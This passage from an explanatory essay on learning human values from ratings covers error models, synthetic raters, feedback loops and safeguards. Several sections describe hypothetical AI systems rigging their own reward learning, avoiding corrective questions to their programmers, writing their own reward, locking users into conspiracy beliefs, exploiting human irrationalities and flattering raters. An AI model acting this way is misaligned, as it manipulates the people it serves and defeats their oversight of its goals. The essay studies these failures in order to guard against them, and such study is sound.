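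The result is much worse if the errors have heavier tails than the true values. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 options have the same small errors as before, but the errors for the other ten have a standard deviation of 5. The top option will be one of those ten more than 90% of the time. It will score about 8 and be worth about 0.3, hardly better than a random choice. Designers could easily overlook the problem, because a check of 50 random options would miss all ten about 60% of the time.

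In this second case, more search can do harm. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values, the top option in a large enough set scores highly almost entirely because of error, and its true value falls back towards the average. Nobody knows how heavy the tails would be for a model of human values. A powerful AI could consider options unlike anything people have rated, which is some reason to expect large errors. Designers can at least check for the problem by having careful judges examine both the options the model scores highest and a random sample.

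### Simulated judges

Designers can't check the corrected model against people's true values, which are unknown, but they can test it in simulation. They write a program that rates options according to values and errors they have chosen, fit their model to the ratings, and check whether the fitted model recovers the chosen values. Hong and colleagues ran simulations of this kind, and Shah and colleagues tested learned planners the same way.

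The test takes little effort and can expose a bad design before anyone collects a rating. For example, if each town plan had only one wording, a simulation would show the designers that they couldn't recover the effect of flattery. They can also simulate judges who don't match the model, such as ones who resent obvious flattery and lower their ratings. If a slight mismatch changes which plan comes out best, they shouldn't rely on the correction.

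Simulated judges have only the errors that somebody thought to give them. The test shows that the method would work if people were like the simulated judges, but real raters may share a bias that none of the simulated judges have. The test would be better if one team wrote the judges and another fit the model without knowing what errors to expect.

### Predictions under changed conditions

The proposer in the LessWrong thread suggested judging a system by how well it predicts what happens when someone deliberately changes the conditions. In a version of the thread's tabby cat example, a woman sees an animal in her garden at dusk and calls it a raccoon. A program that has only learned to copy her labels will also label it a raccoon. A program that models how she sees might classify the animal as a cat and predict that she will change her mind when someone turns on the light. If she does, the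 program's different label was justified.

This test can separate models that ordinary data can't. After 99 days of boring study, someone could tell the student that the exam is cancelled. If he enjoys boring tasks, he will carry on, and if he was working towards the exam, he will probably stop. The test could also separate the two models of anchoring, which differ only in what they predict the buyer will offer when she hasn't seen a number.

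Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that even perfect predictions of a person's judgements under every possible change wouldn't show which influences on them are biases and which reflect her values. If the teacher reads typed copies, her marks will no longer include a bonus for neatness, whether that bonus was a bias or a deliberate reward for courtesy. Designers also can't test every change. They can reword a plan or cancel a mock exam, but they can't reorganise a society to find out how its members would rate the result.

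### Asking raters about the corrections

Designers can put the normative question to the raters. They could show the teacher the essays on which she and the corrected model disagree most, explain each correction, and ask whether she accepts it. If she says that neat work deserves the extra marks, the designers should restore the bonus unless they have a strong reason to overrule her.

People may also accept a correction just because its explanation is plausible. To measure this, designers could mix in sham corrections, which change a rating at random and give an equally plausible reason. If raters accept 80% of the real corrections and 60% of the sham ones, their approval is much weaker evidence for the real corrections than if they had rejected most of the sham ones. Some raters should see the corrections without knowing which rating was their own, since people may defend a rating because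 they gave it.

This test depends on the raters' understanding of the case. A rater who still can't see the security flaw in a piece of code may wrongly reject a correction. Raters who share a prejudice will probably approve a model that keeps it. Raters can also only judge the corrections that designers show them. If nobody suspects that flattery affects the ratings, designers won't ask raters whether to remove its effect.

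## Linking the model to a learned concept of a human

Raters can accept or reject only the corrections that somebody thinks of. An AI that learns about people from books, conversations and psychology papers may learn of errors that its designers overlooked. The last step of the proposal uses this knowledge by connecting the fitted evaluation model to the AI's learned concept of a human.

In the original proposal, information flows from the concept to the model's free parameters, so general knowledge about people helps to settle what the ratings leave open. Information can also flow from the fitted model back to the concept. The AI would then use the model to decide what a human judgement looks like, and perhaps whose judgement counts. The commenter on LessWrong didn't suggest this backward link, but designers can easily create it by accident, either by letting the model generate extra ratings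 or by dropping raters who disagree with its predictions.

### What general knowledge adds

In the simplest version, general knowledge is a Bayesian prior. In the earlier example, residents rated only one description of each town plan. The designers expected flattery to add about 1 point, with a standard deviation of 0.5, which gave plan Y an 84% chance of being better. If the AI has read hundreds of experiments on wording and expects 1.5 points, with the same standard deviation, Y's chance rises to 98% without any new ratings.

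The main attraction of this link is the amount of data. A rating project might collect a few thousand ratings, while a language model learns from a large share of what people have written. Much of that writing is about mistakes, as when people regret purchases, argue over whether a friend was unfair, or explain why they changed their minds. An AI could use such passages to suggest error terms that nobody had listed and to help judge which influences people would reject in themselves.

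Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because writing is also behaviour. The learned concept of a human helps only because it includes people's interpretations of one another, like the labels in Byrnes's factory example, so it also includes the writers' normative assumptions. If most writers share a prejudice, the prior will contain it too, and designers may mistake it for neutral knowledge about people.

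### Whether the AI's concept matches ours

The respondent in the LessWrong thread had three doubts about forming concepts before goals. The most serious was that an AI's concepts might not converge with human ones, which the respondent thought somewhat likely. For example, an AI might predict people's behaviour well using a category that combines free agreement with agreement under pressure. A model that drew on this category would lack a concept of consent.

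The respondent also wondered whether human concepts are efficient only for creatures who care about what humans care about. A program that looks for the most compact description of all its data gains little by distinguishing a sincere thank-you from a polite one if modelling the weather saves more space. The respondent found this plausible but not too likely, since designers might be able to teach the program which parts of the world deserve detail. The respondent's remaining doubt was that an AI might need goals before it could become capable enough to form good concepts, though they thought this only a little likely to be right.

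Language models have made the last two doubts less worrying. They learn from text that is mostly about things people care about, and they form their concepts by predicting this text before anyone trains them to pursue goals. The doubt about convergence is harder to dismiss. An AI's concept could match ours in every situation people have faced and still differ in situations that no person can fully understand, such as a new technology for changing what people believe. An AI that searches for the best available action may well choose one that leads to such a situation.

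Someone who has no idea whether a strange future society would be good may still think that a long discussion is a better way to decide than a quick vote. An AI could learn such judgements about how to decide while remaining unsure about the society itself.

### Feedback at every level

Since the concept may be wrong, people need a way to correct it after the AI has begun to use it. The AI researcher Abram Demski discusses what this would take in *Learning Normativity*, a research agenda for teaching machines what people mean by "should". His main example is children learning a language. The speech they hear contains mistakes, and nobody can state all the rules of grammar, but children still learn correct usage, and some end up better at it than their teachers.

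Demski concludes that an AI shouldn't treat any kind of feedback as certain. Suppose each label is right nine times out of ten, with independent errors, and the AI starts with a 50% probability that an action is good. One "good" label raises that probability to 90%, and two later "bad" labels lower it to 10%. If the AI had treated the first label as certain, the later labels couldn't have changed its estimate. Demski would also like the AI to reinterpret feedback, for example by learning that someone's ratings are less reliable just before lunch, or that "weird" means unusual in one comment and bad in another.

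The rule for interpreting feedback may also be wrong. Designers who can't specify human values can have an AI learn them, but then they must specify how it learns. If the AI learns that too, they need a rule for learning how to learn. Demski thinks each added level of learning gains something but leaves a new rule to specify. He therefore wants one system that accepts feedback at all these levels. In the proposal, people could then object to a single rating, the value of a parameter, the list of errors, or the way the concept of a human informs the model.

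This would allow people to reject a model that fits their ratings perfectly. Demski's example is a model that defines people's values as whatever their feedback indicates. It predicts feedback accurately, but it also treats feedback from a manipulated person as a true report of what that person wants. Collecting more ratings won't expose this problem, but people can object to the model's reasoning.

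The danger is that an AI with a bad enough starting point will misread the objections too. Demski hopes for a *basin of attraction*, a range of starting points from which feedback leads to the same good result, as a marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. A toy formula shows the idea. Suppose each round of feedback halves the error in the AI's understanding of people, but the AI also misreads some of the feedback, which adds the square of the error:

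new error = ½ × error + error²

An error of 0.4 shrinks to 0.36, then to 0.31, and eventually disappears. An error of 0.6 grows to 0.66 and then to 0.77. The edge of the basin is at 0.5. If a better model of people halved the misreading, the edge would move to 1, and an AI that started with an error of 0.6 would recover.

One commenter on the agenda would have the AI treat everything it receives from people, possibly including its own source code, as a message somebody chose in the hope of conveying human values. The commenter says the basin widens as the AI gets better at modelling how people choose such messages. Demski objects that this builds in one particular theory of communication, which the AI might never get beyond. The commenter largely agrees, and admits that essentially no theory shows the AI would get beyond it.

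Demski's own first attempt uses *quantilizers*, which choose at random from the best few per cent of a set of fairly safe options instead of taking the top one. In the earlier example of 1,000 options, ten of which had very large errors, the top-scoring option was worth only about 0.3. A random choice from the top 100 would pick one of those ten about 4% of the time and be worth about 1.5 on average. Demski's system would also learn which options are safe, how to score them and how selective to be. He considers its inability to reinterpret old feedback a big failing, and he worries that a harmful starting point could introduce subtle faults and then no longer be visible.

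### Counting the same ratings twice

Feedback at every level requires information to flow in both directions, so the AI can easily mistake its own output for evidence. Suppose 100 people rate a plan, with an average of 5.3 and a standard deviation of 2. The standard error is 2/√100, or 0.2, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.9 to 5.7. The AI then updates its concept of a human to match these people and uses it to generate 300 more ratings with the same average and spread. If the designers pool all 400 ratings, the standard error falls to 2/√400, or 0.1, and the interval narrows to about 5.1 to 5.5.

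The extra ratings add no information, because they only repeat what the first 100 people said. If the true average is 5.0, the original interval contains it but the new one doesn't. The designers could make the standard error as small as they liked by generating more ratings.

A related problem arises if the AI writes opinions in words and then turns them into numbers, because a model that scores its own answers provides no independent check on them. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) describes this circularity, which earlier research had largely overlooked.

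Ratings generated from general knowledge alone are more useful, since they contain information that the 100 people didn't supply. But they may be biased, and generating more of them narrows the confidence interval without removing the bias. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a test question that 40% of students can answer, but that a language model simulating students answers correctly 60% of the time. The confidence interval is too wide to be useful with six or fewer simulated answers, and it no longer contains the true 40% with about 18 or more.

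Huang and colleagues test the model on similar questions that people have already answered, and choose the largest number of simulated answers for which the interval rarely misses the human average. For yes-or-no questions, this number also estimates how many people would provide as much information as the model. If the AI's concept of a human were as informative as 20 raters, adding it to the 100 real ones would reduce the standard error from 0.20 to only about 0.18, rather than the apparent 0.10.

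### Language models as substitute raters

*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) reviews some encouraging tests of language models as stand-ins for people in surveys. Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real participants in an American election survey, and its answers correlated with human ones at 0.90 to 0.94. Brand and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3.5 to estimate what people would pay for extra laptop storage and memory, and its estimates were 64% to 90% of the human figures. An error of that size might be acceptable in early market research, but simulating more customers wouldn't reduce it.

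The results for values are worse. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared six language models with people's answers to the World Values Survey in four countries. Over 94% of the models' answers differed from the human ones by a statistically significant amount, but a big survey can detect small differences, so that figure doesn't show that the differences were large. The stronger evidence is that in most cases a random sample of just two people was more reliable than the model, even for small demographic groups. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2, for example, the average of two people's ratings typically misses the true average by about 1.4 points.

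Newer models may do better, and Huang and colleagues found that accuracy varied a lot between models and subjects. A network such as Centaur, which predicts behaviour in psychological experiments well, might still predict values badly. The evidence so far doesn't support counting synthetic raters as human raters, but designers can use them to try out questions before paying real people, or as a weak prior whose weight they have checked against human answers.

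### Removing people who disagree

Designers can also lose real ratings. Suppose 60 people rate a policy at 7 and 40 rate it at 3, so the model's estimate is the average, 5.4. The AI treats any rating more than 2 points from that estimate as a mistake, perhaps from someone who wasn't paying attention. It keeps the 7s, which are 1.6 points away, but discards the 3s, which are 2.4 points away, and the average becomes 7.

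After this, the model appears excellent because the remaining ratings are identical and it predicts every one exactly. The AI may also update its concept of a human and conclude that competent people rate this policy at 7. If the 40 people later repeat their view, their ratings will be 4 points from the estimate, and they will look even more mistaken.

The outcome also depends on a small difference in numbers. If 12 of the 60 people had rated the policy at 3 instead, the average would have been 4.92. The 7s would then have been 2.08 points from the average and the 3s only 1.92, so the rule would have removed the 7s and left an average of 3. These changes would have moved the plain average by about half a point but the filtered average by 4 points.

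Demski wants an AI to learn which feedback is faulty, and this example shows how that ability can go wrong. To discount ratings given before lunch, the AI needs evidence that they are faulty besides their distance from its own estimate. Designers could exclude people who answer before the page has loaded, or who give unrelated ratings when they see the same description twice. They would need to check that these rules don't remove one side more than the other. A hierarchical model also offers some protection if it allows for two groups with different values instead of a single group whose members make errors.

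### Influence over what the AI learns

An AI that only watches people can double-count or exclude ratings. One that can also act may change the people it learns from. Learning is *biased* if the AI can predictably push its own conclusions in one direction.

In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) explains how this could happen with a thought experiment called "Cake or Death", after an Eddie Izzard sketch. An AI gives equal probability to the view that baking cakes is right and the view that causing deaths is right. It can make one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask its programmers which view is correct, and it has worked out that they will choose cake.

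If the AI asks, it will come to value only cakes, bake one and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays undecided and causes three deaths, which it scores at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. It therefore avoids asking. If cakes were the easier option, it would give something up to be able to ask. The AI treats the answer as changing its values, although it already knows what the answer will be.

Beliefs about ordinary facts shouldn't work like this. Someone who knows that tomorrow's forecast will convince them it's going to rain should expect rain now. Armstrong extends this rule to beliefs about values:

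expected probability that a view is right after action a = its probability now

This must hold for every view and every action a. The AI can still learn a lot by asking. Its probability for cake may go from 0.5 to 0 or to 1, if it considers the two outcomes equally likely. In the thought experiment, asking would raise the expected probability from 0.5 to 1, which breaks the rule. An AI that obeyed the rule would already be certain about cake and would gain nothing by avoiding the question.

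An AI can satisfy this rule and still refuse to learn which option is right. Suppose the AI will learn which option is easy before it acts, and a reliable source offers to tell it that the right option is the hard one. By symmetry, cake and death remain equally probable, so the rule holds. But the AI expects to score 1.5 if it doesn't listen and 1 if it does, so it refuses. Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold given any fact as well, such as which option is easy.

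### Pitfalls of learning while acting

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) develops this into two conditions. Learning is *unriggable* if the AI's actions cannot change the reward function it expects to end up with. It is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world determine the reward function and the AI only discovers them. Uninfluenceable learning is always unriggable, but unriggable learning is not always uninfluenceable.

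Their chess example shows why the difference matters. A coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black, and the AI is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the AI can reverse the reward, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Either way, there is a 50% chance that the reward is for a white win and a 50% chance that it is for a black win, so the learning is unriggable. The AI still reverses its reward, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

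They also ran experiments with a simulated robot that asks its parents whether to be a banker or a doctor. The robot gets a reward of 10 for collecting money if it should be a banker and 1 for collecting a stethoscope if it should be a doctor. It loses 0.1 for each step. The standard robot accepts the answer of whichever parent it asks first. A *counterfactual* robot aims for the career it would have learned about if it had followed a fixed plan, which here is to go straight to its mother. The table shows the total reward each robot got if the mother's answer is correct.

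| What the robot knows beforehand | Standard robot | Counterfactual robot |
|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | 9.5, after asking its mother | 9.9, without asking |
| Both will say doctor | −0.1, after asking nobody and taking the money | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | 2.45, after asking its father, who is closer | 5.0 |

In the middle row, the robot can predict that it should be a doctor but avoids being told so. By its own estimate it scores well, at 4.9, because it still gives the banker's reward a probability of one half.

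In principle, the counterfactual method works for any learning process. Suppose the designers tell an AI to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour. The AI could then write the reward itself. If they instead tell it to maximise the reward someone would have written if the designers had never switched the AI on, it gains nothing by writing its own note, because that note is no evidence of what that person would have written.

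Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if people can modify the learning process while the AI runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a lot in advance. This conflicts with Demski's wish for feedback at every level. Designers also have to define terms like "asking" and "parent", although they wanted the learned concept of a human to provide such definitions, among other things.

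### Whether an ordinary value learner would manipulate people

Christiano doubts that a normal Bayesian AI would have this problem. In the comments on Stuart Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), he argues that designers would naturally treat people's preferences as fixed before the AI acts, and their words as evidence of those preferences. An AI that knows it can change what people say will then discount the words it has caused, and an AI that doesn't know this has no reason to try to change them. Christiano could not construct a Bayesian agent that fell between these cases.

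Another commenter, jessicata, gives a numerical example. An AI assigns a 40% probability to someone liking heroin. Giving it to them is worth 5 if they like it and −5 if they don't, and their later report will be correct 80% of the time in either case. Giving them heroin has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, and the AI would learn just as much by leaving them alone, so it doesn't give them heroin.

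Armstrong replies that the result depends on the model of the person. Suppose the AI's model treats people as perfectly rational, and the AI can predict that they will ask for more heroin after it forces them to take some. It must then conclude that they like heroin under those conditions. It must also conclude that someone who claims to be happy at gunpoint enjoys being threatened.

Christiano is right about a well-built model, but Armstrong shows how a bad error model could make it fail. The evaluation model therefore needs error parameters for the AI's influence on its raters. For example, if the AI writes the descriptions of the town plans, the model has to account for flattery, or the AI will conclude that flattering descriptions make plans more valuable.

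### Preferences that really change

Christiano's argument assumes that preferences stay fixed, but people change what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person as having a different reward function for each state of mind, and lets the AI's actions affect which state comes next.

In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if an AI shows them to him, he will become a believer and want more. The first one is worth −100 to him and each later one 100. If the AI adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, showing him conspiracy theories yields a positive total from the third step on. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained on clicks have roughly this objective. If the AI instead uses only Bob's initial preferences, it won't show him any. But if Bob starts out as a believer,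 he will stay one, because the AI will try to bring him back if he begins to doubt. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*.

They compare eight objectives and find that each one either rewards undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious to be useful. The corrected model falls under the type they call *privileged reward*, in which designers pick one reward function as the correct one. They list correcting for cognitive biases as an example. This approach requires a normative choice, and it can also lead the AI to change the person so that they no longer hold the privileged values. For example, suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition will push him to become one, and he will then hate his life, with a reward of −10 per step. A corrected model would not prevent this, because Derek has no false belief to correct.

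A shorter planning horizon helps in some cases. An AI that plans only one step ahead wouldn't convert Bob, because the first step is a loss. But it would give people clickbait, which brings an immediate gain and loses their trust later.

Carroll and colleagues also suggest letting the AI act only in ways that every possible version of the person would find at least as good as having no AI. This rules out the worst kinds of influence, but in Bob's case it would require the AI to do nothing. They still expect acceptable compromises to be possible, since people manage to help one another without a theory of whose preferences should count.

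### People who learn from the AI

People can change in this way even if no AI intends it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the average face was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

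A new group of people then did the task on their own and chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. For each of the next 300 arrays, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change theirs. In their first answers, before they saw the network's, they chose "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average and 61.4% by the last part of the experiment. When people learned from other people instead, the bias didn't grow.

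The network exaggerated the bias because its training labels were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate labels with a bias of 3 percentage points, it reproduced that bias. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time. If the faces don't help predict the labels and 53% of the labels are "more sad", a program that has to give one answer is right most often if it always answers "more sad". A model that reports probabilities could answer 53% instead, which is one reason to prefer it for ratings.

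The project involved 1,401 people across several experiments and is good evidence that the loop can occur. The task was brief and had a correct answer, so the size of the effect may not carry over to moral judgements. People also became more accurate when they worked with an accurate AI, so an AI with a well-corrected model might improve its raters' judgement.

Flattery could produce a similar loop in ordinary use. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a study by Cheng and colleagues (2026), which found that flattering responses were common across leading AI models. These responses made people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, and increased their trust in the AI and their preference for it. If these people then rate the AI, their higher ratings will reward the flattery that changed them.

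### Knowledge of human weaknesses

The error parameters describe how people's judgement fails, and an AI with the wrong goals could exploit those failures. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values. An AI that knows only what people value has to offer them something they value in order to achieve its goals.

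They illustrate this with simulated recommendation systems that choose one video a day for each of 150 users. Most of the systems try only to get the user to watch to the end. One that knows both the user's preferences and their weaknesses succeeds about 77% of the time, but leaves users worse off than if they had done something else, with an average reward of −2.4. When a system instead picks the video the user would like best, users watch to the end only 46% of the time, but their average reward is about 3. Of the systems that try only to get users to finish videos, the one that starts out knowing only the user's preferences does the least harm.

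Gorman and Armstrong object to the whole proposal because they would rather have an AI learn values directly than learn biases first and work out values from behaviour. Designers can't easily follow this advice. In the teacher's case, leaving out the neatness term gave a wrong value for the argument. The simulations also suggest that a system that begins with preferences won't stay ignorant of its users' weaknesses. It learned them as it watched what users did, and its results got closer to −2.4.

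Designers could delete the error parameters after fitting and give the acting AI only the corrected model. This would be a sensible precaution, but an AI with a good general concept of a human will still know much of what was deleted. The harm in the simulations also depends on the goal of getting videos watched, so designers would need to give the AI a better goal as well as limit what it knows.

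### One-way links, earlier values and fresh ratings

The simplest safeguard is to let information flow only from the concept to the parameters. Designers can save a copy of the concept before the AI acts, use it to inform the model, and exclude the model's output from the training data. Ratings generated by the model then never count as evidence, and disagreement with the model can't change who counts as a competent judge.

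But a frozen concept can't improve. If the effect of flattery is 1.5 points in the concept but 0.5 in new experiments, somebody has to be able to update the concept. Designers could allow new human evidence to change it while excluding the model's own output. This separation is hard to maintain because people read the AI's answers, adopt some of its opinions, and write the text that later systems learn from. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, the bias passed through the network from one group of people to another, with no software link back from the second group.

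Designers can also define the target as people's values before the AI acted, for example by using only ratings from before its release. The AI then can't change the target by changing people, which removes the incentive that worried Armstrong. But Carroll and colleagues' examples show that the AI may still hold people to views they would have outgrown, or make someone like Derek miserable for the sake of an old ambition. Old ratings also don't cover new situations or include people who were too young to give any. The counterfactual version defines the target as what people would have come to value without the AI. This allows for growth but depends on a prediction that nobody can check.

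Fresh ratings from people the AI hasn't influenced provide such a check for at least part of the model. Suppose designers ask 100 new people to rate a plan that 100 others rated earlier, and the ratings in each group have a standard deviation of 2. The difference between the averages has a standard error of √(0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.28. A drift of one point would usually show up, but a drift of half a point would go unnoticed more than half the time. Designers who want to catch slow changes therefore need several hundred people in each group. They also have to keep these ratings out of the data used to fit the model, or the model will adapt to them.

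People without exposure will be hard to find once an AI is in wide use, and those who avoid it may differ from everyone else. Designers could instead choose volunteers at random to go without the AI for some months and compare their ratings with those of people who kept using it. A difference would show that the AI had changed people's judgement, but the change might be an improvement. For example, someone who learned from the AI that a vaccine works would rate the vaccine differently. Designers would again have to decide which judgement contains the error.
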